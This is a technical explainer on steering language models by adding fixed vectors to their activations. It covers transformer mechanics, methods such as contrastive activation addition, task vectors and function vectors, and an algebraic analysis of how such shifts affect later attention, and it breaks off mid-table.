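# Steering language models by adding fixed vectors: what the vectors carry and when they transfer

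## How a language model computes, and what it means to steer it

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write, it picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The intermediate numbers in this calculation are the model's activations, and they are computed afresh each time. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same for every prompt. Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The simplest method is to add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations at a chosen point in the calculation, whatever the user has typed.

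Whether this works depends on what the rest of the calculation does with the altered numbers, so some mechanics have to come first. One short prompt will serve throughout:

> hot → cold, up → down, big →

Most readers would continue with "small", and so would any capable language model.

### One token through one layer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that every word, comma and arrow in the prompt is one token, and we follow the last arrow because the model predicts the next word from that position. The model looks up a starting vector for the arrow, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the arrow's position in the text. In the original transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), this vector had 512 numbers, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky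 and Martin, 2025). In large models it can have tens of thousands.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the arrow has a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and grows by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another only through it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a whole layer into one line:

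h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output brings in information from other tokens. To compute it for the last arrow, the layer multiplies the arrow's current vector by a weight matrix and gets a query. It multiplies the vectors of the arrow and of every earlier token by two more matrices, which gives each of these tokens a key and a value. Tokens further on play no part, since the model works from left to right. The query and a key together yield a score for how much the arrow should draw on that token:

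attention logit = (query · key) / √d

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing, and d is the number of entries in each. A function called softmax turns the logits into weights that are positive and sum to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then adds up the values of all the tokens in these proportions, and a last matrix brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream.

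A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own matrices. At the last arrow, one head might put most of its weight on "big" and another on the earlier answers "cold" and "down". The attention output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

Elhage and colleagues observed that an attention head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it draws on, while its values and output matrix determine what it takes from those tokens. It is therefore possible to change a head's output without changing its attention pattern. Much of the later argument over steering vectors depends on this observation.

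The feed-forward layer comes after attention and works on each position separately. In the textbook version, it expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and compresses the result back to its original length. Most current models also apply layer normalisation before both attention and the feed-forward layer, which rescales the vector to a standard spread to keep its size under control. The size of an added steering vector therefore matters only relative to the size of the stream it joins.

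*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel between components, across both layers and positions, because the feed-forward layer takes input from a single position and attention heads use only stream states at the current and earlier positions. People steer models by editing the stream because an edit at one token can affect all later layers at that token and, through attention, every later token.

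After the last layer, the model normalises the arrow's final vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score for every entry in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "small" has the highest probability.

### Learning from the prompt

The antonym prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to pick up the task from two worked examples, called demonstrations. Its performance on the task improves even though its weights stay fixed and only the context and activations change. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call this in-context learning. A prompt with demonstrations is few-shot, and one without them, such as "big →" alone or a bare request for the opposite of "big", is zero-shot.

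These terms became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. In that paper, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 demonstrations. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so the examples helped only a little on that test. They matter far more in a prompt like the antonym one, because "big →" alone doesn't indicate that the next word should be an antonym.

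Jurafsky and Martin report that demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve results, and they suggest that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the task is and what form the output should take. On this view, the antonym prompt conveys both the task of giving opposites and the format of one lower-case word after an arrow. Anything extracted from the model's activations on such a prompt could easily contain both.

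The last arrow in the full prompt and the arrow in "big →" alone are the same token, processed with the same weights, but the stream holds different numbers because attention in the full prompt has carried over information from the demonstrations. By the top layer, whatever the demonstrations contributed to the choice of "small" must be in the stream at the last arrow. This suggests recording the state there, or the difference the demonstrations make to it, and putting it into a run without demonstrations. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes a simple version, which averages the recorded states over many prompts like "hot:cold, old:" and adds the average to the stream when the model processes a new word.

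*Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls all such methods implicit in-context learning and gives two reasons for wanting it. Demonstrations make every prompt longer, which takes more compute, while a stored vector takes up no room in the prompt. Results with demonstrations can also vary widely with small changes in the order or format of the examples.

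### The additive shift

The operation itself fits on one line:

h → h + αv

Here h is the model's state at some point, v is the steering vector, which is the same for every input, and α is a number. Whoever steers the model must choose three things.

The strength α sets how far the state moves along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The effect also depends on the layer, since many later layers process a shift made early on, while a shift near the top acts almost directly on the scores over words. The shift can be applied at a few tokens of the prompt, at the last token only, or at every token the model generates. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that repeating the shift at successive positions lets it influence the whole response.

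The state h can be the residual stream or the output of an attention layer. The two choices are similar because the model adds the attention output to the stream. In the usual design, adding αv to that output is equivalent to adding αv to the stream between attention and the feed-forward step.

Although v is fixed, its effect on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* points out. Adding the same vector can greatly change one sentence and leave another unchanged.

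An early example of steering comes from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which mainly used GPT-2-XL, a tiny model by current standards. The researchers ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the stream at one layer in both runs, and subtracted one record from the other. When they added the difference to the stream, the model completed the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. They called this method activation addition. Making the vector took two one-word prompts and no training.

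They also measured the effect of a vector for weddings. In GPT-2-XL, the steered text contained wedding words more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 of 48, and became less effective after that. The paper elsewhere recommends the middle layers, so the choice of layer can matter a great deal, and a rule of thumb may not find the right one.

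One printed sample hints that a steering vector can carry over more of its source sentence than the intended topic. The wedding vector for this sample was made from a sentence about constantly talking about weddings, minus its negation. Given the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the steered model continued with someone who is going to talk about the wedding in an episode of a show, and who explains that the episode is about how one is supposed to talk about weddings. The topic carried over, and the source sentence's emphasis on talking seems to have carried over too. A single sample proves little, and a model that writes about weddings will sometimes write about talking anyway.

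### Two senses of "post hoc"

Critics often describe steering vectors as "post hoc", a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In machine learning generally, a post hoc method is one applied to a model after training. In that sense the label is true of every steering vector but not very informative, because it also applies to every other method that leaves the weights unchanged.

Li and colleagues mean something narrower, and the term has their meaning from here on: the shift arrives after the layer has computed its attention pattern. By the time αv joins the attention output, queries have met keys, softmax has set the weights, and the head has already drawn on whichever tokens it was going to draw on. The shift changes what comes out of that layer and leaves the pattern as it was. Their own alternative also works on a finished model with frozen weights, but it adds its correction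 to the attention logits, before the softmax, and so can change which tokens a head draws on. (The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 under the title *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*.)

They take this to be a reason why steering vectors generalise poorly. They argue that an additive shift cannot control how information flows through the model, so it tends to stay tied to the task it came from. The premise is right for the layer in question but less clearly right for the whole model, because the next layer computes its queries and keys from the shifted stream, and its attention pattern may well change. In activation addition, for example, Turner and colleagues add their vector to the input of a layer, where it can affect that layer's attention but not the attention of the layers below. "Post hoc" therefore describes only when the shift is added, and the conclusion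 about generalisation needs separate evidence.

### What counts as a new case

A test is in-distribution if its inputs resemble those used to make the vector, and out-of-distribution if they differ in some way that might matter. For a vector made from antonym prompts with arrows, further antonym prompts with arrows are in-distribution, even when every word in them is new. Beyond such clear cases, the researcher partly decides where to draw the line, so a claim that a vector "generalises" means little without knowing how the test inputs differed. Li and colleagues draw the line between datasets, counting five as in-domain and seven as out-of-domain, while a stricter experimenter could count a change of punctuation as out-of-distribution.

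Four kinds of change matter for steering vectors:

- **New wording or format.** The task is still antonyms, but the prompt uses colons in place of arrows, or asks for the opposite in a full sentence.
- **New task.** The antonym vector goes into a prompt that calls for translation, or a vector from film reviews goes into a question about science.
- **New prompt context.** This concerns mostly vectors for traits, such as politeness or a tendency to flatter. The trait stays the same, but the surrounding text is different: another standing instruction at the top, say, or a long piece of writing where the vector came from short test questions.
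- **New setting.** The model works as an agent, carrying out a job over many steps with software tools, and the shift now bears on what it does as well as on what it writes.

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. Because a vector captures "opposites" perfectly, it could work under any change of punctuation but be useless for translation.

Even demonstrations written out in full transfer unevenly between tasks. Li and colleagues gave models a mix of demonstrations from other tasks, treating each target task as if it had none of its own. On SST-5 (grading the sentiment of a sentence in five steps) and CSQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions), the mix did better than no demonstrations and better than demonstrations from the best single other task. On CREAK, a collection of claims to judge true or false, it made results worse. Tasks therefore seem to share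 something a model can use, mixed with material that interferes. When demonstrations are in a prompt, attention can give the unhelpful ones little weight. A fixed vector is added whole, at the same strength, for every input, so it is unclear why a vector computed from one task should work on another.

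## How steering vectors are made and where they are added

How much a steering vector carries over to a new prompt depends first on how it was made. Making one requires choosing which texts to run through the model, which token and layer to read activations from, and how to combine those readings into one vector. The vector must then be inserted somewhere in the model, and methods differ in how they do this. Although they are commonly described as "adding a vector", one overwrites a hidden state, and two others also rescale the model's own activations.

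### Averaging over contrasting pairs

Activation addition, the "Love" minus "Hate" method of Turner and colleagues, gets its vector from a single pair of prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. In their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), each pair comes from a multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Both prompts contain this question and differ only in the answer letter that follows it. The positive prompt ends with the letter for "Yes, I consent to this change", and the negative prompt ends with the other letter.

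The model processes both prompts, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

where N is the number of pairs, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the recorded states for the positive and negative prompt of each pair.

Suppose the stream had three numbers per token instead of thousands, and two pairs gave these readings:

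| | h⁺ | h⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, −1) |

The mean difference is v = (2, 1, 0). If the state at some token of a new text is h = (0, 2, 5), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (1, 2.5, 5), and steering with α = 2 changes it to (4, 4, 5).

The first number rises by 2 in both pairs, so it is the best candidate for representing the behaviour. The changes in the third number go in opposite directions and cancel out. The second number changes only in pair 2, which suggests that it reflects something about that question. Half of that change still remains in v, so it is added every time v is used for steering.

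Averaging over hundreds of pairs mostly cancels such accidents, which is why Panickssery and colleagues used so many. But it can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. In their data, the activations always separated by answer letter, whatever the behaviour, so if the target answer were "A" in every pair, the vector would contain the difference between the two letters as well as the behaviour. Making "A" the target answer in half the pairs cancels the letter difference, like the third number above.

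Panickssery and colleagues steer the model by adding αv at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. They chose the layer by testing all of them on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Large values of α made the text worse. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor because the method runs the model without training it.

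Implementations of CAA vary in where they add the vector. The original version changes only how the model processes the answer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies CAA to refusal and adds the vector at every token position, which also changes how the model processes the question.

### Reading a task from demonstrations

Contrasting pairs suit traits that have an opposite. A task such as "give the antonym" has a less clear opposite, so for tasks researchers usually compute the vector from the model's internal state on a prompt that contains demonstrations.

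Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this with a single prompt. Applied to the antonym example, their procedure begins with a dummy query, say "hot → cold, up → down, old →". The researcher records the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L and calls it θ, the task vector. Next the model runs on "big →" alone. When it reaches layer L, the researcher deletes the state at the arrow and puts θ in its place:

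h → θ

The remaining layers then continue as usual and, if all goes well, produce "small".

The recording prompt uses a dummy query because attention may bring information about the real query to the arrow before layer L. A state recorded with "big" as the query could already contain the answer, "small", and the experiment would then prove nothing about the task. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, but that worked poorly.

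Overwriting h with θ is the same as adding θ − h, which varies from prompt to prompt, so it is not a fixed shift and has no strength α to adjust. It also erases any information about "big" stored at the arrow by layer L, so the layers above have to retrieve the word again through attention. They evidently can, since on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, the method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations in the prompt. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense and the researchers inserted a task vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form with 95% accuracy.

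The only free choice is the layer L, which Hendel and colleagues picked by testing each layer on a development set. The best layer was a similar intermediate one in all the models they tried, even though the models had different numbers of layers.

Later researchers often use "task vector" to mean something else. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), for example, uses it for the simpler method described earlier, which adds an average of arrow states to the stream. Averaging makes a dummy query less important because no single query contributes much to the result, and adding the vector keeps the information already in the arrow's state. Readers who see "task vector" in a results table therefore need to check which operation was used.

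### Choosing attention heads by their effect

An averaged hidden state contains everything that the arrow had accumulated by that layer, including much that has nothing to do with the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, wanted only the part that carries the task from the demonstrations to the last token. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens, so they looked for the heads responsible. Their search, described here for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, runs as follows:

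1. For each task, run 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each, and average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Make spoiled prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot → down, up → cold, big →". The demonstrations no longer show a consistent task, and the model finds the right answer less often.
3. Run a spoiled prompt again, but replace the output of one head with that head's average from the correct prompts. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
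4. Repeat this for every head, with 25 spoiled prompts per task, and average the results over all prompts and tasks.

The quantity in step 3 is the causal effect of a head:

effect = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, spoiled prompt as it is)

If replacing one head's output raised the probability of "small" from 0.10 to 0.25, that head's effect on that prompt would be 0.15. The test is causal because it changes the head's output and measures how the answer's probability changes. A head whose output differs between tasks but doesn't influence the answer scores zero.

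GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the largest average effect over 18 tasks. For most tasks, more heads added little. They scaled the number up for larger models, to 100 heads in the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. At the last token, the selected heads in GPT-J put most of their attention on the answers in the demonstrations, here "cold" and "down". The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

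v = Σ ā(head), summed over the selected heads

The ranking averages over tasks, so the same ten heads are used for every task. A new task requires new averages from those heads, but not a new search for heads.

Todd and colleagues add v to the stream at the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way up the model, which is layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. For longer outputs, they also add it at each generated token. The selected heads sit in several layers, but their summed output is added at only one. They justify this on the grounds that the stream is additive, which gives nearby layers a common space, and they cite evidence that swapping neighbouring layers has little effect.

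Selecting heads made a large difference. Without demonstrations, GPT-J solved 5.5% of the items in six tasks. Adding the plain average of the hidden state raised this to 9.5%, while adding the function vector instead raised it to 57.5%.

### One vector for every layer

The methods so far intervene at one layer, whereas demonstrations in a prompt influence every layer. A short derivation shows what they do in each. Take one attention head and one token of the query. The token draws partly on the demonstrations and partly on the query itself. Let Z(D) be the sum of the exponentials of its attention logits over the demonstration tokens, and Z(Q) the same sum over the query tokens. The softmax divides by the total of both, so the head's output splits into two parts:

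output = μ · (output from the demonstrations alone) + (1 − μ) · (output from the query alone), with μ = Z(D) / (Z(D) + Z(Q))

If the exponentials sum to 3 over the demonstrations and 1 over the query, μ is 0.75. Demonstrations thus push the output away from its value without them, and a steering vector might imitate that push. *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) and *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) both motivate their methods this way. The imitation is imperfect because μ and the output from the demonstrations both depend on the current token, while a steering vector is constant. The demonstrations also multiply the query's own contribution by 1 − μ, which addition alone cannot do.

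**In-context vectors.** Liu and colleagues worked mostly on style and safety, with pairs such as an offensive sentence x and an inoffensive paraphrase y. They run x and y through the model separately, without any template or instruction. For each sentence they record the state at the last token in all layers and join these states into one long vector. Subtracting the vector for x from the vector for y gives a difference d for each pair, and the in-context vector is the unit-length direction v that maximises

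(1/k) · Σ (v · d)²

over the k pairs. They then cut v back into one segment per layer. The experiments used very few pairs, often five.

This is the first principal direction of the differences, and it is close to the mean difference but not identical. For the two differences in the worked example, it is about (0.83, 0.54, −0.13), while the mean difference scaled to length 1 is (0.89, 0.45, 0). Squaring gives longer differences more weight, so the result is closer to pair 2's difference than the mean is. Squaring also gives v and −v the same score, so someone has to check against the pairs which of the two leads from offensive to inoffensive.

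Liu and colleagues add λv at every layer, where λ plays the role of α, and then rescale the state to its original length. The rescaling keeps the numbers in a range that later layers can handle, but it also means that a strong in-context vector weakens everything else in the stream. In the worked example, steering with α = 2 turned (0, 2, 5) into (4, 4, 5). Rescaling gives about (2.9, 2.9, 3.6), so the third number falls even though v is zero there. The paper's formula applies the shift to every token, while the caption of its overview diagram mentions only the tokens of the response.

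**I2CL.** Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, a different group from the Li and colleagues who proposed attention routing, let the model's own output shrink or grow explicitly. They run each demonstration on its own and record the attention output and the feed-forward output at the last token of every layer. The averages over demonstrations, ā and m̄, form what they call the context vector. During a new query, each layer computes

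h(new) = h(old) + (λ₁ā + β₁a) + (λ₂m̄ + β₂m)

where a and m are the layer's own attention and feed-forward outputs for the current token. With λ = 0 and β = 1, this is the unmodified model.

Each layer has its own four coefficients, 128 in total for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They start at λ = 0.1 and β = 1, and a short training run then adjusts them to make the correct labels of the demonstrations more likely. During training, the researchers add a little random noise to the stream so that the coefficients don't depend on the stream's exact values. Calibration takes one or two minutes on one graphics processor, and the coefficients still work when the researchers replace the demonstrations with others from the same task.

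I2CL is more than an additive shift because β can differ from 1. This extra freedom seems to help. A variant that only added the context vector averaged 63.6% accuracy on nine classification tasks, against 75.1% for the full method. But that variant also required λ to be positive, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of rescaling from the benefit of subtracting. When Li, Xu and colleagues averaged and injected whole hidden states instead of the two outputs, accuracy fell slightly below that of the unmodified model. They suspect that hidden states, which accumulate from layer to layer, make the coefficients harder to train.

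Researchers can also train the vector itself. This approach predates the use of averages. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) kept a small GPT-2 model frozen and trained one vector per sentence to make that sentence as probable as possible. *AxBench* (2025) traces steering in language processing to such trained vectors and says that safety researchers adopted variations, including mean differences, in late 2023.

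Peng and colleagues train vectors to imitate demonstrations. Their task is visual question answering, in which a model has to answer a question about an image, and they give each layer a vector v and a weight α. For every training question, the frozen model runs once with 32 randomly chosen demonstrations and once with only the question and the added vectors. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce

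KL(output with demonstrations ‖ output with vectors) + λ · (error on the correct answer)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the importance of the second term. The demonstrations change from question to question, so the vectors should pick up what the demonstrations have in common and ignore the details of any one set.

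LIVE has 131,104 trainable numbers, and the main experiments used 8,000 question-answer pairs for each dataset. Imitation was the more important part of the training. Removing it lowered accuracy on one of the two datasets by about 17 points, while removing the error term for the correct answer lowered it by about 4.

### Before and after the output projection

Adding a vector to an attention output is usually equivalent to adding it to the stream right after attention, as mentioned earlier. The algebra shows why, and why this no longer holds if the vector enters before the layer's output matrix. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector z and multiplies it by the output matrix W_O. In the notation of Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, the attention output is zW_O + b_O, where b_O is a fixed vector called a bias. (A model without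 this bias behaves as if it were zero.) The stream after attention is then

h(mid) = h(old) + zW_O + b_O

Adding v to the attention output, after the projection, gives

h(old) + (zW_O + b_O + v) = h(mid) + v

Adding a steering vector v to one layer at every token has the same effect as changing the bias from b_O to b_O + v, which is a small permanent edit to the model's weights. A vector added at only some tokens can't be replaced by this edit, because a bias acts on every token.

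Adding a vector u before the projection is different, because W_O transforms it along with everything else:

(z + u)W_O + b_O = (zW_O + b_O) + uW_O

Adding u before W_O shifts the stream by uW_O. If u affects only one head, the shift can point only in certain directions. Todd and colleagues point out that W_O splits into one block per head, and that a head's own output has fewer numbers than the stream. Suppose a head produces two numbers, the stream has three, and the rows of the head's block are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Then u = (1, 2) adds 1 · (1, 0, 2) + 2 · (0, 1, −1) = (1, 2, 0) to the stream. Every shift through this head has the form (p, q, 2p − q), so no choice of u can add (0, 0, 1).

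Function vectors avoid the problem because Todd and colleagues average the head outputs after the projection, when they already have the same width as the residual stream. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) replaces the outputs of selected heads with their averages before the projection. To get the resulting change in the stream, subtract the head's current output from its average and multiply the difference by the head's block of W_O. This change depends on the current output, so it varies with the input, as it does with the original task vectors.

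Adding a vector to the attention output after the projection is equivalent to adding it to the residual stream at the same layer and tokens, if nothing comes between the attention output and the stream. Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, normalise the attention output before adding it to the stream, which changes any vector added before the normalisation. In most models, adding a vector right after attention also differs from adding it at the end of the layer, because the layer's feed-forward step then processes the vector. In GPT-J, the two are equivalent because the model computes the attention and feed-forward outputs in parallel from the same input.

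### What the methods require

| Method | Data | Training | Where the vector enters | To redo for a new task or trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Hundreds of contrasting pairs | None | Added to the stream at one layer, at all tokens after the prompt | Pairs, average, choice of layer |
| Task vector | One prompt with demonstrations, plus a development set | None | Replaces the state at the last token in one layer | Demonstrations, choice of layer |
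| Function vector | 100 prompts per task, plus spoiled prompts to rank heads | None | Added to the stream at one layer, at the last token | Averages for the same heads |
| In-context vector | A handful of pairs | None | Added at every layer and token, then rescaled | Pairs, direction, strength |
| I2CL | A few demonstrations per label | Four coefficients per layer | Mixed into attention and feed-forward outputs at every layer and token | Averages and calibration |
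| LIVE | Thousands of labelled questions | One vector and one weight per layer | Added to the output of every layer, at the query tokens | All vectors and weights |

All six methods need examples of the desired answer or behaviour, and at least part of each method has to be repeated for a new task.

Researchers still use these methods, though they are at least two years old. Woo and colleagues (2026) compared their method with task vectors, function vectors, in-context vectors and I2CL. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) compares its method with the same four and LIVE. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses function vectors to study how models handle negated sentences. CAA is now mainly a basis for other methods. For example, *Referring Multiple Regions with Large Multimodal Models via Contextual Latent Steering*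 (2026) takes its contrasting pairs from incorrect image captions and their corrected versions.

Researchers sometimes change an older method when they use it as a baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues adapted in-context vectors from style to classification by treating the query as the negative example and the answer as the positive one. Peng and colleagues instead subtracted the state for a question from the state for the question with its answer. Ding and colleagues describe task vectors as added to the model, whereas the original method, by Hendel and colleagues, replaced the state. An older method's low score in a newer paper may therefore partly reflect these changes.

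## What a fixed shift can and cannot change in later layers

The case that Li and colleagues make against post hoc shifts has four steps:

1. The shift joins the attention output after that layer has computed its attention pattern.
2. The shift is the same for every input.
3. In-context learning works by matching queries to the most relevant tokens, so whatever tasks have in common should lie in this matching.
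4. An additive shift therefore cannot control how information flows through the model, and it often stays tied to the task it came from.

The second step is implicit in their formula, where the shift doesn't depend on the prompt. They present the third step partly as a hypothesis. They also object that a vector of fixed size holds only limited information, but that limit would apply wherever the vector was added.

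As noted earlier, the first step holds only for the layer where the shift enters. A function vector enters about a third of the way up the model, so roughly two thirds of the attention layers run after it. Yet Li and colleagues write that, by the time the vector arrives, the model has "already settled into a distribution shaped by its own attention dynamics".

### The next attention layer

Suppose the shift has added v to the residual stream at every token, and take one head in the next attention layer. Leave normalisation and word position aside for now. The head computes its logit from the state h_i of the token that supplies the query and the state h_j of the token that supplies the key. The query matrix, the key matrix and the division by √d combine into one matrix M:

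logit(i, j) = h_iᵀ M h_j

The ᵀ means that the vector is written as a row, so that the product is a single number. With v added to both states, the logit becomes

(h_i + v)ᵀ M (h_j + v) = h_iᵀMh_j + h_iᵀMv + vᵀMh_j + vᵀMv

The first term is the original logit. The terms h_iᵀMv and vᵀMv don't contain j, so they add the same amount to the logit of every token that i could put weight on. Adding an amount c to all the logits multiplies every exponential by e^c, and the softmax divides that factor out again. Only one new term has any effect:

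vᵀMh_j

This term raises or lowers token j's attention score by an amount that depends on the residual stream at j and is the same for every query token.

For a numerical case, let states have two numbers and let M leave vectors unchanged. Take v = (1, 0), with the state (2, 1) at "cold" and (1, 3) at "big". The new term is 2 for "cold" and 1 for "big", a gap of 1. Now compare two later tokens, A with state (1, 0.5) and B with state (0, 1), and suppose they can put weight only on these two words:

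| | Logits before ("cold", "big") | Weight on "cold" before | Logits after | Weight on "cold" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2.5, 2.5 | 50% | 6.5, 5.5 | 73% |
| Token B | 1, 3 | 12% | 4, 5 | 27% |

The percentages change by different amounts, but the odds of "cold" against "big" rise by a factor of e, or about 2.72, for both tokens. No choice of v could raise the weight on "cold" for A and lower it for B.

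This algebra predates steering. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) expands the logit in the same way for the constant biases that many models add to their queries and keys, and Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that removing the key bias does not affect attention. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, applied the result to steering. Adding the same vector to all the keys leaves attention unchanged, while adding one to the queries multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a factor that depends only on the difference between their keys. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) gives models a learned bias of the same form, with one score per token, and describes it as a positive gate on that token for every query.

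A fixed shift in the residual stream also adds the same constant vector to every value in an attention head. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output gains that constant too, whatever the weights are. The output is therefore the average of the old values under the new attention weights, plus the constant.

A fixed shift therefore redirects later attention bluntly, though the bonus still depends on content. If v increases attention to the answers in demonstrations, it does so wherever they stand in the prompt. Each head also has its own M, so one vector can increase attention to answers in one head and to punctuation in another. The change is uniform only at the start. Once A and B have mixed the values in new proportions, their states have changed by different amounts, and the next layer computes its queries from those states. For the vectors that Li and colleagues criticise,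 the change stops being uniform even sooner. These vectors are added to the attention output, so in most models the feed-forward step of the same layer processes them before any further attention, and what it adds differs from token to token.

The derivation also leaves out normalisation. Real models divide each state by its size before attention. The shift changes the size of some states more than others, so the terms without j no longer cancel exactly, and the strength of the bias varies somewhat with the query. If v is large compared with the stream, it also makes the normalised states more alike, which shrinks the original logits. Torop and colleagues avoid this by adding their vectors after the normalisation.

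Most current models also use rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This makes the logit depend on the distance between the two tokens, with a different M for each distance. All three extra terms then vary with j, so adding v can increase attention to tokens at certain distances as well as to tokens with certain content. Torop and colleagues omit rotary positions for brevity and expect their results to need only minor modifications. This is correct for a vector added after the rotation, but a shift in the residual stream is added before it.

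The cancellation also requires adding v at every token, so shifting fewer tokens can make the effect on attention more selective. Function vectors are usually added only at the last token. The query there still gains the bias vᵀMh_j over all earlier tokens. If a token generated afterwards is not shifted itself, its logit changes only at the shifted position, by h_iᵀMv. This change depends on the later token's own state, so the shift can affect different tokens' attention to that position by different amounts. Something similar happens in contrastive activation addition, which shifts the answer but not the user's prompt.

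### How much of the effect runs through attention

A steering vector can redirect attention, but its effect may not depend on doing so. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this for refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each generated token, they ran the model without steering, stored all its attention weights, and then ran it with steering while forcing it to use the stored weights. The steering effect fell by only 8.83% on average. It fell by 64% when they instead kept the value vectors from the unsteered run.

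They also removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values, which is the constant from the derivation apart from normalisation. This reduced the effect by 47%, and removing the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward layers reduced it by 45%. These parts interact, so the percentages don't add up to a whole. For this behaviour, Li and colleagues are right that the vector does little to direct the flow of information, though it still steers the model strongly. The result might differ for a task that depends on finding the right word in the prompt, which Cheng and colleagues did not test.

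Shifts applied only to the queries give nearly the opposite evidence, because they can act only through attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to the others, especially at higher strengths, and the models got worse at reasoning and retrieval. Luo and colleagues then removed the directions in which keys vary most from the steering vector. Removing directions that covered only 20% of this variation restored the models' abilities but also eliminated most of the steering. A narrower correction, which removed only the components that pull attention away from the most attended tokens, kept over 95% of the steering and cut the damage by a factor of five to seven. Redirecting attention coarsely can evidently change behaviour,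 but it does harm when it takes attention from tokens the model needs.

Torop and colleagues compared query shifts with value shifts on questions that invite common misconceptions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, multiple-choice accuracy was 72.0% without steering, 79.0% with the value shift and 84.4% with the query shift. When the model had to write its own answer, the share of true and informative answers was 46.1% without steering, 83.1% with the value shift and 65.8% with the query shift. Torop and colleagues suggest that query shifts do well on multiple choice because the prompt already contains the correct answer, so putting more weight on that answer helps. This fits the derivation, since a bias over tokens can only select from what is in the prompt. In Gemma 2, however, the multiple-choice advantage was under one point, so the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from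 one model.

### The same correction for every input

Li and colleagues criticise two properties at once, the late arrival of the shift and its constancy. An experiment by Woo and colleagues pulls them apart. Their method, Attention-Patching, also corrects the attention output after the layer has computed its pattern. But its correction has a fixed part and a part that depends on what the heads have just produced at that token. They tested each part alone on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, averaging accuracy over twelve classification tests:

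| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
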